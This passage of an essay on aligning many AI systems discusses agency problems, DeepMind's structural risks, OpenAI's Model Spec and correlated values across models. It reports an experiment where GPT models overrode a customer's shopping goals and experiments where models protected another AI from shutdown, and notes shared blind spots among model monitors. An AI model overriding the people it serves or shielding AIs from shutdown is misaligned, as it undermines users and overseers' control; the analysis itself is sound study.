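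There is a little evidence from real models. In a 2023 experiment described in their comment on Hanson's post, S. Phelps and R. Ranson gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task and found that both overrode the customer's objectives. This is an ordinary agency problem of the kind Hanson expects people to manage.

Hanson's argument works best for one principal and one agent under a functioning legal system. The pig farmers don't have an agency problem. They need a tax or a treaty, which economists also know a good deal about. But governments have to pass the tax and enforce the treaty, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments will be losing their reasons to listen to people at the time when people most need government help.

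### Why DeepMind set structural risks aside

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, by Shah and colleagues, divides the dangers of AI into four areas. In misuse, a person tells an AI to do harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend. In a mistake, the AI does harm without knowing it. In structural risk, harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's controls would not have prevented it.

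The pig farms fit this definition exactly. Shah and colleagues also put most failures involving many people and many AI systems under this heading, citing Critch and Krueger.

They then left structural risks out of the plan, because each such risk often needs its own solution, and the solutions often involve new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't create. This division of labour is reasonable, since a company that can retrain its own model still has no power to tax its competitors. They added that their work would still help, because a government that wants to regulate how models behave needs developers who can train a model to a given standard. Even so, the plan covers only the part of the problem that a single company can solve.

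### What developers tell their models to value

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models have to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

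When instructions conflict, the model follows a chain of command. OpenAI sets firm limits, developers who build products on the model can direct it within those limits, and users can direct it within the developers' limits. For example, a travel company might tell the model to recommend only its partner hotels. If a customer asks for the cheapest hotel in town, the model normally still follows the company's instruction.

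Many of the rules are only defaults. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), written before the reorganisation, explains that the model can insult a user who asks it to, because his request outranks the default against abuse, but that a hard limit prevents it from helping a user with a bomb.

OpenAI also wrote that benefiting humanity is its own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". If OpenAI trained its models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own idea of what is good for society, it would in effect be deciding what is moral for all their users. That is a good reason not to train them this way, but the policy also means that if ten pig farmers each asked their own copy of GPT for help, each would probably get an honest warning about resistant bacteria and then the help they asked for.

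Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. He regretted that OpenAI had moved the control of side effects from the level nobody can override to one users can override, although according to Anthropic's model Claude Opus this made no practical difference. The sections OpenAI removed as style guidance included those on being curious and on loving humanity, and Mowshowitz objected to calling loving humanity a matter of style.

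He contrasted OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue, and thought the gap between the two had widened. The difference matters when the people a model serves disagree. A ranking usually settles the dispute by who gave the instruction, regardless of who is right, whereas a model that relies on good character has to judge the request itself. That may protect someone the ranking leaves out, such as a neighbour of the pig farm, but it makes the model's choice harder to predict. The two approaches overlap, since OpenAI's hard limits also protect outsiders and its models also have to use judgment.

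Neither approach solves the problem of many systems. A chain of command addresses the multi/single case, in which one model must decide what to do when OpenAI, a developer and a user want different things. If a customer's GPT bargains with a hotel's Claude, OpenAI's chain doesn't rank the customer against the hotel. A developer that trains its model to refuse harmful but profitable work may also lose customers to one that doesn't, so the least scrupulous developer can matter as much for values as for containment. And anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it to value something else.

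### Whether many models have many sets of values

Hundreds of thousands of companies use AI, but a few developers train most of the models they rely on. If a million agents run on the same model, they share whatever its developer got right or wrong about its values, even if each works for a different customer.

Different developers' models aren't fully independent. Developers train them on much of the same internet. Many build on Chinese models such as Qwen, and some Chinese developers trained theirs on the answers of American models. A developer that copies a rival model's abilities this way may also copy its habits, including some that nobody chose. In the peer-preservation experiments, all eight models sometimes protected another AI from shutdown, which is at least consistent with the behavior having a common origin.

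Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* explains why shared faults are hard to notice. When one unusual case misleads every agent, they all reach the same wrong conclusion with high confidence and none raises an alarm, so the error looks like agreement to the person in charge.

Suppose a government asks five models whether a plan would harm people. One plan in five is harmful, and each model fails to flag a harmful plan 10% of the time but never flags a harmless one. If none of the five flags the plan, the chance that it is harmful is about one in 400,000 when the models' mistakes are independent. When they all miss the same harmful plans, the chance is about one in 41, the same as after asking a single model.

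*Distributional AGI Safety* notes that agents copied from one base model may be less at odds with one another, which makes it easier for them to work together. Such similarity helps if their values are good. But if the values are slightly wrong, all the agents will tend to err in the same direction, and a balance of power between them offers people little protection.

Counting models, or even companies, exaggerates how many independent attempts at good values there are. To find the actual number, researchers would have to test models from different developers on the same hard moral cases and see whether they go wrong on the same ones. A developer that wanted to be an independent check on the others would have to avoid training on their models' answers.

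### Humanity's values without a single machine

Bostrom's most ambitious kind of motivation selection was indirect normativity, the instruction to do what people would wish for after long reflection. It suits a machine that nobody can stop, because such a machine can carry out everything people would wish for.

Suppose five powers each control a fifth of the world's resources, and only one of them has a machine that follows this instruction. That machine could still achieve some of what humanity wants. If people would wish that nobody went hungry, and the world is rich enough, a fifth of its resources will feed everyone. But if they would wish that nobody built a certain weapon, any one of the other four powers could defeat that wish by building it. The machine would have to bargain with all four, and might have to give up other things that people want in exchange.

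If all five powers gave their machines the same instruction, they would have much less to fight over and less reason to race. The machines might still reach different answers, because each would have to guess what billions of people would think after reflection they have never done. If the answers differed, somebody would have to choose between them. Each power would also want proof that the others' machines follow the instruction.

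Current developers aren't moving in this direction. In the October Model Spec, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, OpenAI warned against models that decide what a user truly wants or which future is the right one for people to choose. The model may point out that a user might regret an angry email, but it should not act as if the user had already made the decision it predicts they would eventually reach. Bostrom's machine would act on that kind of prediction on behalf of all humanity.

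With many AI systems, working out what humanity wants becomes mostly a job for people and their institutions, with AI as an adviser. *Distributional AGI Safety* describes steering a network of agents as "more akin to system governance than single-agent value alignment". One advantage is that people can change their minds, and no programmer has to get the instruction right the first time. But this only works if the choices of voters and governments still have some effect, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that influence.
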